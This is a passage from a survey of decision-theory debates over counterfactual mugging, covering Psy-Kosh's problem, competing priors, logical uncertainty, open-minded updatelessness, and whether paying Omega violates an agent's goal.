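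The guarantee can also fail if the prediction changes abruptly with the agent's policy, for example if Omega rewards only agents that are certain to pay. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy ratifiable. They count beliefs as reasonable only if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a position that never occurs.

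The guarantee can also fail if the agent and its simulation cannot randomise independently. In an example from the same paper, the agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the agent and the simulation can randomise separately, choosing a box at random gains 50¢ on average. If they always do the same thing, any box the agent takes will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of containing $3, so it pays $1 for one.

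### Psy-Kosh's problem

Psy-Kosh's problem, named after a LessWrong user, produces a conflict like that in counterfactual mugging, but among agents that all exist. In one version, ten copies of an agent share a bank account. Omega tosses a fair coin and shows a marble to nine of them on tails and to one of them on heads. It then makes a single offer to the copies that saw a marble. If they accept, the account loses $1 on tails or gains $5 on heads. (The problem is sometimes stated with heads and tails swapped.)

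Before the toss, accepting is worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. A copy that sees a marble should think there is a 90% chance that the coin landed tails, because nine times as many copies see a marble on tails as on heads. Accepting is then worth 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.40. So the best policy is to accept, but each copy that sees a marble seems to have reason to refuse.

A few changes turn counterfactual mugging into this problem. In the initial mugging, paying costs $1 on tails and earns $5 on heads, and Omega puts the question to a simulation. In the changed version, Omega lets the agent choose 90% of the time on tails and 10% of the time on heads, and applies the agent's choice in every case. The ten copies are one way to make these percentages exact.

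The number of copies can also vary. Suppose there are *N*, of which *N* − 1 see a marble on tails and one sees a marble on heads. After a copy sees a marble, accepting is worth (6 − *N*)/*N* dollars:

| Copies | Chance of tails after seeing a marble | Value of accepting then | Value of accepting before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 6 | 83% | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 | 90% | −$0.40 | $2.00 |
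| 100 | 99% | −$0.94 | $2.00 |

With two copies, one copy sees a marble whether the coin lands heads or tails, just as one agent hears "tails" in each branch of the simulation argument. As the number of copies grows, the value after seeing a marble approaches −$1, which is what paying is worth to an agent that is certain of tails.

The figure of −$0.40 is calculated as if each copy's answer alone decided whether the offer was accepted, but on tails nine copies receive the offer. Suppose Omega picks one copy at random from those that saw a marble and acts on its answer. On tails each of the nine has a one-in-nine chance of being picked, while on heads only one copy saw a marble, so it is certain to be picked. For a copy that has seen a marble, the chance that the coin landed tails and the copy is picked is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. The chance that the coin landed heads and the copy is picked is also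 0.1. If the copy is picked, heads and tails are therefore equally likely, and accepting is worth $2.

Suppose instead that the offer takes effect only if everyone who saw a marble accepts. A copy that expects the others to accept could prevent the loss on tails by refusing, so −$0.40 is the right figure and it refuses. A copy that expects the others to refuse can make a difference only on heads, so it accepts. If the copies can randomise independently, the best policy is to accept with probability about 0.93, which is worth about $2.06 and is ratifiable. If they cannot randomise and always act alike, no policy is ratifiable, even though accepting is worth $2.

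Someone who accepts in Psy-Kosh's problem, however many copies there are, might argue that they should also pay Omega, since being almost certain of tails is nearly the same as being certain. Someone who refuses to pay can answer that, with any number of copies, one of them sees a marble when the coin lands heads and can earn the $5 by accepting. But if Omega does not simulate the agent, no one hears "tails" when the coin lands heads, so an agent that hears it can only lose money by paying.

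## Which beliefs the policy should be judged by

The $4,950 figure for the policy of paying Omega comes from a prior that gives heads and tails an even chance and ignores anything else the agent might meet. With a different prior, refusing can be the better policy. Anyone who defends paying as part of the best policy therefore has to say which prior makes that policy best, and why an agent that now knows more should still use that prior.

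### A predictor that rewards refusing

This prior leaves out No-mega, the predictor from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* that rewards anyone who would have refused Omega. Paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 0.33. A commenter put the threshold at 9/29, or about 0.31, by counting the payment as 1 and the prize as 10, as if Omega had asked for $1,000. An agent that thinks it equally likely to meet either predictor should refuse Omega, because refusing is then worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475.

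One commenter replied that No-mega is irrelevant because the puzzle stipulates that Omega has appeared. Another objected that an updateless agent is not supposed to update. If the agent can use the fact that Omega has appeared, why can't it also use the fact that the coin landed tails? An agent that uses both facts only loses money by paying.

The objection shows a drawback of the first reply. Omega's appearance is an observation, just like the result of the toss, and an updateless agent ranks policies without using either. Even in front of Omega, the agent must count what its policy would earn from No-mega, just as it counts what the policy would earn if the coin had landed heads. It can argue that No-mega was always unlikely, but it cannot dismiss No-mega as absent.

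A later reply in the thread argued that the agent has much more reason to expect Omega than No-mega, and no more reason to expect No-mega than a third predictor that rewards people who would pay. If No-mega and the third predictor are equally likely and offer the same prize, they cancel out. The objector accepted that a response to Omega can matter even in worlds where Omega never appears, but concluded that the usual explanations of why an updateless agent pays are incomplete, because the answer depends on *p*. A refuser who looks only at what can still happen does not need to estimate *p*.

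### How far back the prior lies

With Nesov's coin, the prior seems easy to find, because the agent sets aside how the coin landed and is left with a probability of one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* replaces the coin with an urn that contains either a red or a blue marble. If the marble is red, Omega gives 1,000 units of utility to an agent that would have given up 1,000 if it were blue. The marble is blue, and Omega asks the agent for the 1,000 units.

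In this version, the agent has spent years trying to work out the colour, and its estimate of the probability of red has gone up and down. Suppose the agent thought red was 70% likely at age twenty and 30% likely at forty. The policy of paying is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 400 by the earlier estimate and −400 by the later one. The agent held both estimates before Omega said anything. A community of forecasters has also been running a prediction market on the colour without the agent's knowledge, and Omega now shows the agent a chart of the prices.

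One commenter would use the agent's current beliefs. But if those include Omega's announcement, then by the same rule Nesov's agent should refuse to pay. Another would use the probability of red given that Omega set up the game, leaving out what Omega then revealed, but admitted that it is tricky to say exactly what information that includes. Meacham's rule uses the agent's initial credences, or its present opinion of what they were. This specifies which time's beliefs to use, but they are the beliefs the agent held when it knew least.

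The agent could also judge the policy by someone else's beliefs. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggested that the agent should consider how Omega came to choose the question. A reply warned against adopting Omega's own probabilities, because some muggings are bad deals. Suppose Omega asks for $10 and would have given $1,000,000 in a branch that Omega thought likely but the agent always thought extremely unlikely. By the agent's own prior, paying is worthwhile only if that branch had more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance.

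The designer of an artificial agent may choose its prior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that such a prior is part of what is being evaluated, so it makes little sense to judge the agent's policy by it. The paper instead judges the policy using the uncertainty of the designer or a third party. An agent can choose perfectly by its own prior and still do badly by anyone else's, so an updateless agent's approval of its own policy is weak evidence that the policy is good.

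### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Nesov's follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay on an even digit. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit considers odd and even equally likely, so the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. But this digit could never have been odd, and the agent may be able to prove it.

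The case for paying anyway starts from the position of someone writing the agent's program. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012), a programmer who thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even will want the program to pay later, even if it has by then proved that the digit is even. To the program, this looks like being asked for money because 2 + 2 = 4. But an agent that would stop caring about the odd branch after doing the calculation has reason to rewrite itself beforehand. An agent with no reason to rewrite itself therefore seems to need a fixed "logical prior", which keeps giving weight to branches that the agent has shown to be impossible.

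*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same conflict between two agents. A "stupid" agent that cannot compute the digit should pay, while a "smart" agent, to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1, should refuse. But a stupid agent that builds a smart one will want it to pay. The notes propose that the smart agent inherit a logical prior from makers who could not compute the digit. It would then pay Omega, but it would still compute the digit and bet correctly if someone offered it an ordinary bet.

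Such a prior has to give weight to theories that contradict themselves, like ordinary arithmetic plus the claim that an even digit is odd. The workshop's first idea was to add axioms at random, as long as no short proof of a contradiction appeared. This could get stuck, because adding a statement and adding its negation might each produce such a proof. The version that worked gives weights to several theories, some perhaps inconsistent, and draws random valid proofs from them, with probabilities that depend on the length of the proof. To estimate the value of running a program, it uses the proofs about what would follow if the agent ran it. But someone still has to choose the weights, so this doesn't settle which prior to use.

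Using a digit also makes it harder for Omega to predict the agent. With a physical coin, Omega can work out what the agent would do on hearing "tails". If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if it were even, but an agent that checks the digit will find that it is odd. Nesov's Omega therefore alters a copy of the agent's program so that the step that tests the digit gives the opposite answer.

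A commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega used 0 instead of a digit of pi, so that the other branch was one in which 0 is odd. Nesov answered that the digit affects little else that the agent knows, so it is fairly easy to isolate, whereas changing whether a small number is even would affect far more. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if 1 were even, because it depends on how Omega's program handles the question. There is an objective answer to what the agent would do if it were merely told that the digit was even.

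This is a form of the problem Schwarz finds in functional decision theory, which requires the agent to suppose something mathematically false. Soares and Fallenstein run into it when they try to state updateless decision theory formally, and they are not sure that there is a satisfactory way to reason from such suppositions.

### Ignorant enough to pay, informed enough to understand

Demski writes in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that the agent should be ignorant enough about a mathematical coin to pay, but not so ignorant that it misunderstands the deal and does something random. Suppose the coin's outcome depends on whether a very large number is prime. Quick tests for small factors could move the agent's probability well away from one half, and it isn't obvious when the agent should stop testing and choose a policy.

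A commenter tried to make the problem precise with an agent that decides by searching for proofs. The agent can search only short proofs, while the predictor can also search medium-length ones, which are enough to work out what the agent will do. Only a long proof can show how the coin lands. On heads, the predictor pays $10,000 if it has found a medium-length proof of the statement "if the coin is tails, the agent pays". The agent looks for proofs of how much each act would yield on tails and on heads, adds the two amounts, and chooses the act with the highest total.

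There is a short proof that paying brings −$100 on tails and $10,000 on heads, a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if a refuser received the $10,000 on heads, which would require the predictor to find a medium proof that the agent pays if the coin is tails. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would show that the coin is not tails, and by assumption no medium proof can show whether the coin is heads or tails. The agent therefore pays.

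The commenter who devised this example thought its apparent success for updateless choice was misleading. Unlike the people who set up the problem, the agent does not know that the coin is hard to calculate. According to the commenter, an agent too weak to calculate the coin is also too weak to prove that the calculation is hard. For all the agent can prove, a medium proof that the coin is heads might exist. In that case "if the coin is tails, the agent pays" would be true of every agent, because anything follows from a false condition, and the predictor would reward refusers as well. The agent cannot rule this out, so it never discovers what refusing would bring. It pays without comparing the two policies, because it has found a total for paying and no better one for refusing.

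One respondent pointed out that the agent may not need a proof that a calculation is hard, because experience or the assumptions behind cryptography could make it confident of this. It could then think for a short, fixed time, choose the program that looks best, and run that program from then on. But after so little thought, its beliefs might be so poor that it chooses a terrible program, and if it thinks for too long, it may learn the coin's result. Nobody in the exchange had a rule for when the agent should stop thinking.

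### When the other branch was always absurd

Another commenter under the same post imagines an Omega that asks for $1 and says it would have given $100 if the second prime number were 4. The second prime is 3, and an agent could be uncertain of that only by forgetting what a prime number is.

The discussion moved towards the view that the answer depends on how Omega picks its statements. Suppose Omega is as likely to pick a true statement as a false one. It asks the agent for $1 when the statement is false, and gives the agent $100 when the statement is true if the agent would have paid for a false one. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $1 = $49.50, so the agent can reasonably pay even when the statement turns out to be absurd. If Omega instead searches for false statements, an agent that pays loses $1 every time, even if the statements are too complicated for it to judge.

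On this view the agent is uncertain about which statement Omega would pick, not about whether 4 might be prime, so the mathematical coin becomes an ordinary one. Nesov had similarly suggested treating the position of the digit as random. Without a selection process of this kind, the argument for paying fails in the second-prime case, because it relies on an earlier point at which someone would have accepted the deal, and nobody who understood this deal would ever have accepted it. A digit of pi is different because people who understand the deal can still be unsure of the digit.

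The agent must still decide how much of its knowledge to ignore. The commenter who proposed looking at Omega's selection process noted that the agent must ignore its knowledge that the process led to this question. The agent could also reason from an earlier point, perhaps the initial conditions of the universe, but the commenter did not know whether that would change the answer.

### Committing early or learning more

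Martín Soto argues that agents face a basic trade-off between learning and commitment. If an agent learns the trillionth digit of pi and lets it guide all its choices, it gives up what it could have gained from deals like Omega's. But if it never uses the digit, it does badly whenever the digit is useful, such as when a quiz-show host asks for it.

An agent that knew which situations lay ahead could use the digit in the quiz and ignore it with Omega, but agents rarely know this. Soto argues that an agent that learned everything and then decided what to ignore would already have lost the benefit of commitment, because its decision would depend on what it had learned.

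The trade-off matters most when agents predict each other, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a version in which a driver, Alice, faces a perfect predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor keeps going, the predictor keeps going and she gets −1. If her policy is to keep going whatever happens, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. The second policy is better, even though following it would make her crash and get −10 if the predictor ever kept going.

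Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before learning much about the other. If each expects the other to give way, both may commit to driving on and crash, even though each followed the policy that looked best by its own prior. Soto was responding to the hope that superintelligent AI systems would avoid such conflicts by being updateless. He thinks strong updateless commitments might make conflicts worse, because different systems may not start from compatible priors.

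Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents do use what they learn, and have no reason to avoid information unless someone intends to punish them for having it. Soto agreed, but objected that an agent's past self had to decide how much weight to give later discoveries, and may have decided badly because it knew so little. Another commenter proposed that when one driver has committed to keeping going, the other should also keep going often enough to make the commitment unprofitable. Soto doubted that this would always deter the committed driver, who might have a different idea of fairness and punish anyone who departed from it.

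A third suggestion was to remain updateless about observations but update on calculations, so that thinking would never put an agent at a disadvantage. The agent would pay after an ordinary coin toss but refuse when the coin was a digit of pi that it had worked out. A commenter on Demski's later post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) takes a similar position, keeping the prior for physics and learning about logic. Soto answered that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information, and that other agents might still gain by not updating on calculations. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in an example from the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, where the combination of a safe is the answer to a mathematical problem. Being ignorant of the answer then feels exactly like being ignorant of what is in the safe.

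None of this shows that Nesov's agent should refuse to pay, because Omega is not competing with the agent and follows a fixed rule. Soto's argument counts against the more ambitious claim that agents will generally do well if each follows the policy that is best by its own prior.

### Revising the prior

Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of. A "closed-minded" agent keeps its old policy, while an "open-minded" agent works out what prior it should have had from the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. This differs from updating, which shifts probability among possibilities the agent has already considered.

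Suppose Alice expects the predictor to swerve. When it keeps going, she considers for the first time that it might be "crazy", meaning that it keeps going whatever her policy is. Let *p* be the probability she should have given this at the start. The policy of always keeping going is worth −10 × *p*, and the policy of swerving when the predictor keeps going is worth −1, so swerving is better if *p* is above 0.1.

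If Alice decides that *p* should have been one half, staying on course is worth −5, so she swerves. If she decides it should have been 5%, staying on course is worth −0.5, so she does that even though the predictor is heading straight at her. An agent that updated in the usual way would swerve in both cases, because it would be choosing between −1 and −10. Alice is therefore still updateless, since she changes her prior in response to the new possibility but not to the sight of the oncoming car.

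Open-mindedness leaves Alice open to manipulation. A normal predictor can keep going just to make her think of crazy predictors, and if she then swerves, she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being closed-minded. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. But then, if *p* is one half, she follows a policy worth −5 when another is worth −1. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior, and they prefer following that policy.

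They leave open how to choose the revised prior. One proposal is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but critics reply that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Philosophers also dispute how much new theory is needed. Many think orthodox Bayesianism cannot deal with discoveries of new possibilities, but de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* argues that it is well suited to them.

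Open-minded updatelessness fits Nesov's agent well, since the agent had never heard of the game before Omega spoke. The agent would ask what prior it should have had, give heads a probability of one half, and pay. The result of the toss gives it no reason to revise that prior, because tails was always one of the possibilities. But if it then thinks of No-mega, it has to revise its prior again and may end up refusing to pay.

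In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski argues for open-mindedness with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week, forever. Each time, Omega reports the result of the same coin toss and asks for another $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead. Judged by the prior, the deal is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for having given $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Some commenters were happy to keep paying, and one saw no real difference from a single mugging with a recurring payment.

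Demski also sketches a way to justify paying only some of the time, by treating the branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails, rather than their average. It then pays twice, because that gives the largest product, $20,500 × $300. If it maximised the average, it would pay all five times and end with nothing on tails. Demski presents this as a rough idea, and it is unclear why the tails branch would join the bargain, since it only loses.

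Demski's other example is Lizard World, a planet whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of updating. It works like No-mega. If an agent's prior gives Lizard World a 1% chance and the reward is $1,000,000, refusing Omega is worth $10,000 and paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950 = $4,900.50. An agent that updates stops counting the lizards' reward once it is sure it lives on Earth, but an updateless agent keeps counting it. According to Demski, the usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega depends on the unstated assumption that their prior describes the case correctly and contains nothing like Lizard World. Yet an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities.

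Commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that a reasonable prior would give such worlds very little weight, and that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel each other out. Demski conceded that the post had overstated the problem, but still expected imaginary worlds to outweigh the agent's knowledge of its own world in many situations.

Demski's remedy is for the agent to learn which prior it ought to endorse and change its policy accordingly. One commenter thought that ordinary updateless choice could already do this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other loses the agent $10,000, and a long calculation shows which envelope has the $100. The best policy according to the agent's prior is to do the calculation and open that envelope, so the agent learns without revising its prior.

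Demski replied with the example of an AI system that is unsure whether it should value rainbows or puppies but can find out. Making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Finding out first is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. But suppose that, under each set of values, what the system would make in the world where the other set is correct matters just as much. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while finding out first is still worth 95. The system would make rainbows even after learning that puppies were what mattered. Updateless choice thus lets an agent learn under some priors but not others.

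Demski therefore wants a standard for judging one prior better than another, beyond the fact that an agent has it. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai likewise says he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior were arbitrary. A commenter replied that the prior is subjective, because each prior suits agents in the kinds of world to which it assigns high probability, and none is best in all of them. If so, an agent whose prior gives No-mega a high enough probability is as justified in refusing Omega as Nesov's agent is in paying.

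## Whether paying violates the agent's goal

An agent that pays Omega wants money both before and after the coin toss. Critics say it gives up $100 for nothing and so acts against its goal. Defenders reply that refusing, not paying, conflicts with the goal, because agents that refuse make less money on average. The two sides often mean different things by "acting against a goal".

### Four senses of violating a goal

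An act can violate an agent's goal in at least four senses:

- In fact: another act open to the agent would have served the goal better, as things turned out.
- In expectation: another act has a higher expected utility by the agent's present beliefs.
- As policy: no policy that is best by the agent's prior includes the act.
- In purpose: the act shows that the agent is pursuing something other than the goal.

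Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire would have been richer without it, but buying it may still have had higher expected utility. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has saved the taxi fare, so the drive served their goals in fact but not in expectation.

The table applies the four senses to the losing act in each case. It assumes that the agent's goal is its own holdings in the actual world, with survival counted in dollars. It also assumes that the predictor is occasionally wrong and that the prior includes only the game described.

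| Losing act | Violates the goal in fact? | In expectation? | As policy? | In purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the driver in town | Yes, by $1,000 | Yes, on both standard theories | No | No |
| Paying Omega on tails | Yes, by $100 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Leaving the thousand when both boxes are full | Yes, by $1,000 | Yes, on both standard theories | No | No |

All three acts actually violate the agent's goal, because the agent chooses after the ride has been given, the coin tossed or the boxes filled. By then, refusing would leave the agent richer by exactly the amount it gives up.

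If the driver predicts perfectly, every traveller who reaches town pays. Whether this changes the entry for the hitchhiker depends on why the driver is never wrong. If the driver could make a mistake but never does, a traveller who pays could still have refused. The driver would then have been wrong, and the traveller would have been alive and $1,000 richer. Paying therefore still violates the traveller's goal, even though no one ever keeps the $1,000 by refusing.

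If the driver cannot be wrong, no traveller who reaches town can refuse to pay, because the driver leaves anyone who would refuse in the desert. The only alternative to paying is then to have been left there, which is worse, so paying does not violate the traveller's goal and the entry changes to no. The answer is also no if a traveller who cannot refuse has no choice to evaluate, because an act with no alternative cannot be worse than an alternative. The same reasoning applies to the transparent boxes.

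It does not apply to Omega. Even if Omega cannot be wrong, an agent that refuses on tails keeps its $100, and Omega will have predicted the refusal. So if the predictors are infallible, paying Omega is the only one of the three acts that actually violates the goal.

Whether the acts violate the goal in expectation depends partly on the decision theory. Both standard theories count paying the driver and leaving the thousand as losses. Functional decision theory does not, even for an agent that has updated, so under it the entries for the driver and the boxes change to "no". The entry for Omega stays the same for an agent that has updated on tails, though it could change if the agent suspected it was Omega's simulation.

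Judged as a policy, refusing violates the goal in all three cases and paying violates it in none, although a prior that gave enough weight to No-mega would change the result for Omega. Each side can accuse the other of a violation, because paying still falls short in expectation.

One can test whether an act violates the goal in purpose by changing the predictor and seeing what the agent does. Suppose the driver gives everyone a ride, whatever they would do in town. A traveller who pays out of gratitude will still pay, but one who only wants to follow the best policy for staying alive and keeping money will not. Similarly, if Omega gave everyone $10,000 on heads, an agent following the best policy would keep its $100 on tails. An agent that pays only when the benefit depends on whether it would pay is probably not paying out of generosity.

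For the hitchhiker and the boxes, this is good evidence that the agent still has its original goal, because its policy leaves it alive, or with a million dollars, in the actual world. The policy of paying Omega only loses the agent money on tails. The test rules out generosity here too, but two explanations for paying remain. The agent may care only about its actual holdings and think that following the best policy is the right way to pursue them, or it may care about what would have happened on heads.

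### Actual holdings or an average over what was possible

An agent that wants money might want as much as possible in the world as it is, or it might want a high average over everything that could have happened. Its choices before the toss do not show which goal it has, because heads and tails are both still possible and the policy of paying is worth $4,950 under either goal. After tails, paying is worth −$100 under the first goal but still $4,950 under the second. If the agent's goal is the average, paying Omega does not violate it in any of the four senses.

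*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines a similar ambiguity. Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, so applying it requires knowing which of an agent's attitudes determine its ends. The paper defines an act's prospect as what the act would lead to in each possible state of the world, and it compares two standards. Under "open prospects", the agent's ends depend on its preferences among the prospects it can still bring about. Under "initial prospects", they depend on its preferences among the prospects it had at the outset, including what would have happened in branches it now knows are not actual.

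Nesov's agent should refuse by the standard of open prospects, because it can now only lose $100 or lose nothing, but it should pay by the standard of initial prospects. Paying doesn't require it to obey a former self, because it still prefers the gamble that pays $10,000 on heads and costs $100 on tails to no gamble. An agent that refuses has the same preference but thinks it doesn't matter once the coin has landed.

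The paper finds the standard of initial prospects intuitively implausible, but argues that an agent who meets one standard does nothing wrong by that standard, even if it fails the other. A critic who wants an agent to satisfy both is switching between two ideas of what its ends are. It is easy to make the same switch with Omega, judging by open prospects when saying that the payer wasted $100 and by initial prospects when saying that the refuser missed out on $4,950.

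A third standard, "outcomes only", counts the agent's attitudes to final outcomes but not to gambles. The paper uses it to justify a rule that an agent should not choose an act whose outcome is worse in every state. Whether paying breaks this rule depends on which states one counts. Paying is worse in tails, because the agent loses $100 instead of nothing, so it breaks the rule if tails is the only state, but not if heads also counts, since paying is better there.

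DiGiovanni, who argues that rationality doesn't require consistency over time, thinks that success can be defined only from the present perspective. On this view, the traveller in the desert and the traveller in town are two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. The traveller in the desert succeeds if the driver expects payment, and the traveller in town succeeds by keeping the fare.

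DiGiovanni illustrates this with the traveller's mother, who values the traveller's survival as much as the traveller does. She meets them in town, and the driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to burn it, even though the rescue served her goal too. But the comparison leaves out the prediction, because the driver never considered what the mother would do. Burning the money is therefore not part of any policy that led to the rescue. If the driver had given the traveller a ride only because the mother would burn $5, people who favour paying the fare would probably tell her to burn it. The example does show that sharing someone's goal does not by itself give a person reason to carry out their plan.

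### Caring somewhat about the other branch

Wei Dai has suggested that an agent might care about the other branch, but less than about its own. Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent values a dollar in the heads branch at *w* dollars in its own. Since heads and tails were equally likely, it should pay if *w* × reward is more than $100. A fully updateless agent has a *w* of 1, and an agent that cares only about the actual world has a *w* of 0.

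*w* only has to be above 0.01 for Nesov's reward of $10,000, but above about 0.99 for Dai's example of $101. An agent could care very little about the other branch and still pay Nesov's Omega, but refuse the $101 deal. A fully updateless agent would accept both if Omega predicts perfectly. If Omega is right 99% of the time, being a payer raises the chance of the reward by 98 percentage points. Even a fully updateless agent would then refuse the $101 deal, because 0.98 × $101 is $98.98, which is less than the $100 payment.

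The simulation argument had the same threshold of one cent per dollar, but there the money went to a real person, whereas here nobody receives it. Someone who finds it odd to care about an unreal branch may find it just as odd to care about it a little.

Partial concern also reduces the conflict between policy and act without removing it. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the reward is $150. Before the toss, when heads and tails count equally, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25. After tails, paying is worth 0.5 × $150 − $100 = −$25. The agent would therefore want to commit to paying before the toss, but would refuse after tails if it had not committed. With this *w*, the conflict arises for any reward between $100 and $200.

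### Whether selfish values change with what one learns

Dai's suggestion comes from a puzzle about selfishness. Selfish people care more about themselves than about others, but nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its goal could concern only its own perceptions, for instance how much pleasure it feels.
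- Its goal could concern the world and never change, with a detailed description of the agent built in from the start.
- Its goal could concern the world but change with experience. It would begin by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who had not made the same observation.

An agent refuses to pay Omega if its goal concerns its perceptions. It also refuses if its concern narrows with experience, so that after seeing tails it no longer cares about a version of itself that would have seen heads. An agent with a fixed description of itself can avoid this change, but Dai does not think humans start out that way. Human values may instead be tied to the person one is now, in which case refusing to pay would express them accurately.

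A commenter under Dai's post gives an example in which everyone affected is real. An egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Beforehand, the egoist does not know which copy they will be. The generous choice gives them an expected 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit and the selfish one gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so they hope the copy that chooses will be generous. But if that copy is also an egoist, it will take the single unit, because it now cares only about the person it turned out to be.

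Another commenter objected that selfishness does not need a detailed description, because a brain can point to the person it belongs to, just as an address in a computer's memory picks out whatever that computer has stored there. On this view, a selfish agent can care about one individual, including what would have happened to that individual in other branches. Selfishness alone therefore does not determine whether an agent should pay.

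Dai asks what people should do when they realise that their values have changed in this way. They could freeze their current values or rewind them to an earlier point. Someone who freezes them after seeing tails keeps the $100 but would pay in later muggings, because they would still care about every branch that starts from that point. Someone who rewinds them to just before the toss pays now. But Dai points out that someone who rewinds them to before their first observation is no longer selfish at all. Anyone who defends paying by rewinding therefore has to say where to stop, just as someone who defends it by appealing to the prior has to choose a prior.

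Whether paying widens the agent's goal depends on what that goal was before the coin toss. If the agent cared about every way its life might go, paying keeps that goal and refusing narrows it. If it cared about the money it actually ends up with, and averaged over heads and tails only because it did not know which was actual, it widens its goal by still giving weight to heads after learning that the coin landed tails.

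The narrower goal is more plausible for Nesov's agent. The agent does not care even about real worlds where the coin lands heads, so it would be strange for it to care about a heads branch that does not exist anywhere. Its best defence for paying is that the policy serves its actual holdings, which was true in expectation before the toss but is no longer true once the coin has landed tails.

### Friends, insurance pools and charity

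People sometimes accept losses that resemble paying Omega, and their reasons may show whether they care about branches that did not happen. In one example, Bob spends $100 on a losing lottery ticket as a favour to his neighbour. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* disagreed about whether repaying him resembles paying Omega. Bob has lost money and Omega has not, so someone who repays Bob may be responding to his loss and not to the $10,000 the ticket could have won.

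To make the cases more alike, suppose Bob is leaving town for good, and that he bought the ticket only because he correctly expected his neighbour to repay him whether it won or lost. One of the last two tickets was the winner, so being someone who repays is worth 0.5 × $9,900 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900. Someone who would not repay never gets the favour, as in the desert, and someone who repays after losing has gained nothing, as with Omega. A selfish neighbour who repays Bob violates their goal in expectation. Many people would repay him anyway, but probably because they think they owe him the money, so their willingness is weak evidence about whether to pay Omega.

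Another close comparison is an insurance pool that collects money after the damage. Suppose one of a hundred houses will burn down, at a cost of $200,000, and the households agree to share the cost equally, so each will owe $2,000. Without the pool, each household has a 1% chance of losing $200,000. The average cost is the same, but most people would prefer to lose $2,000 for certain. After the fire, 99 households know that they will pay $2,000 and get nothing back. If one of them is selfish, paying now violates its goal both in fact and in expectation, although paying was part of the best policy before the fire.

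Members of a real pool usually have other reasons to pay. A court may enforce the agreement, next year's fire may be in their own house, or they may care about the family that lost its home. Without these reasons, the household is in much the same position as Nesov's agent, except that it has made an agreement and its money goes to someone in need. Ordinary insurers avoid the problem by collecting premiums in advance, when paying still has the higher expected utility. Contracts and advance premiums are necessary partly because some people on the losing side no longer want to pay.

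The comparison with charity comes from the writer Scott Alexander, whom *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) quotes. Alexander imagines a poor person who tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before God decided, the poor person had resolved to give charity if their positions were reversed, but only if the other would have done the same. Alexander thinks someone who would pay in the mugging might agree to give here too, and would then be "most of the way to morality".

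The argument resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Alexander mentions two complications. The poor person may be unable to predict what the rich one would have done, and may not have made the resolution before learning that they were poor.

Another difference is that the policy of paying in counterfactual mugging raises the average amount of money, while a gift from a rich person to a poor one leaves it unchanged. Suppose one person has $90,000 and the other $10,000, and the rich one gives the poor one $10,000. The average is $50,000 with or without the gift, so someone behind the veil has reason to favour it only if money does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

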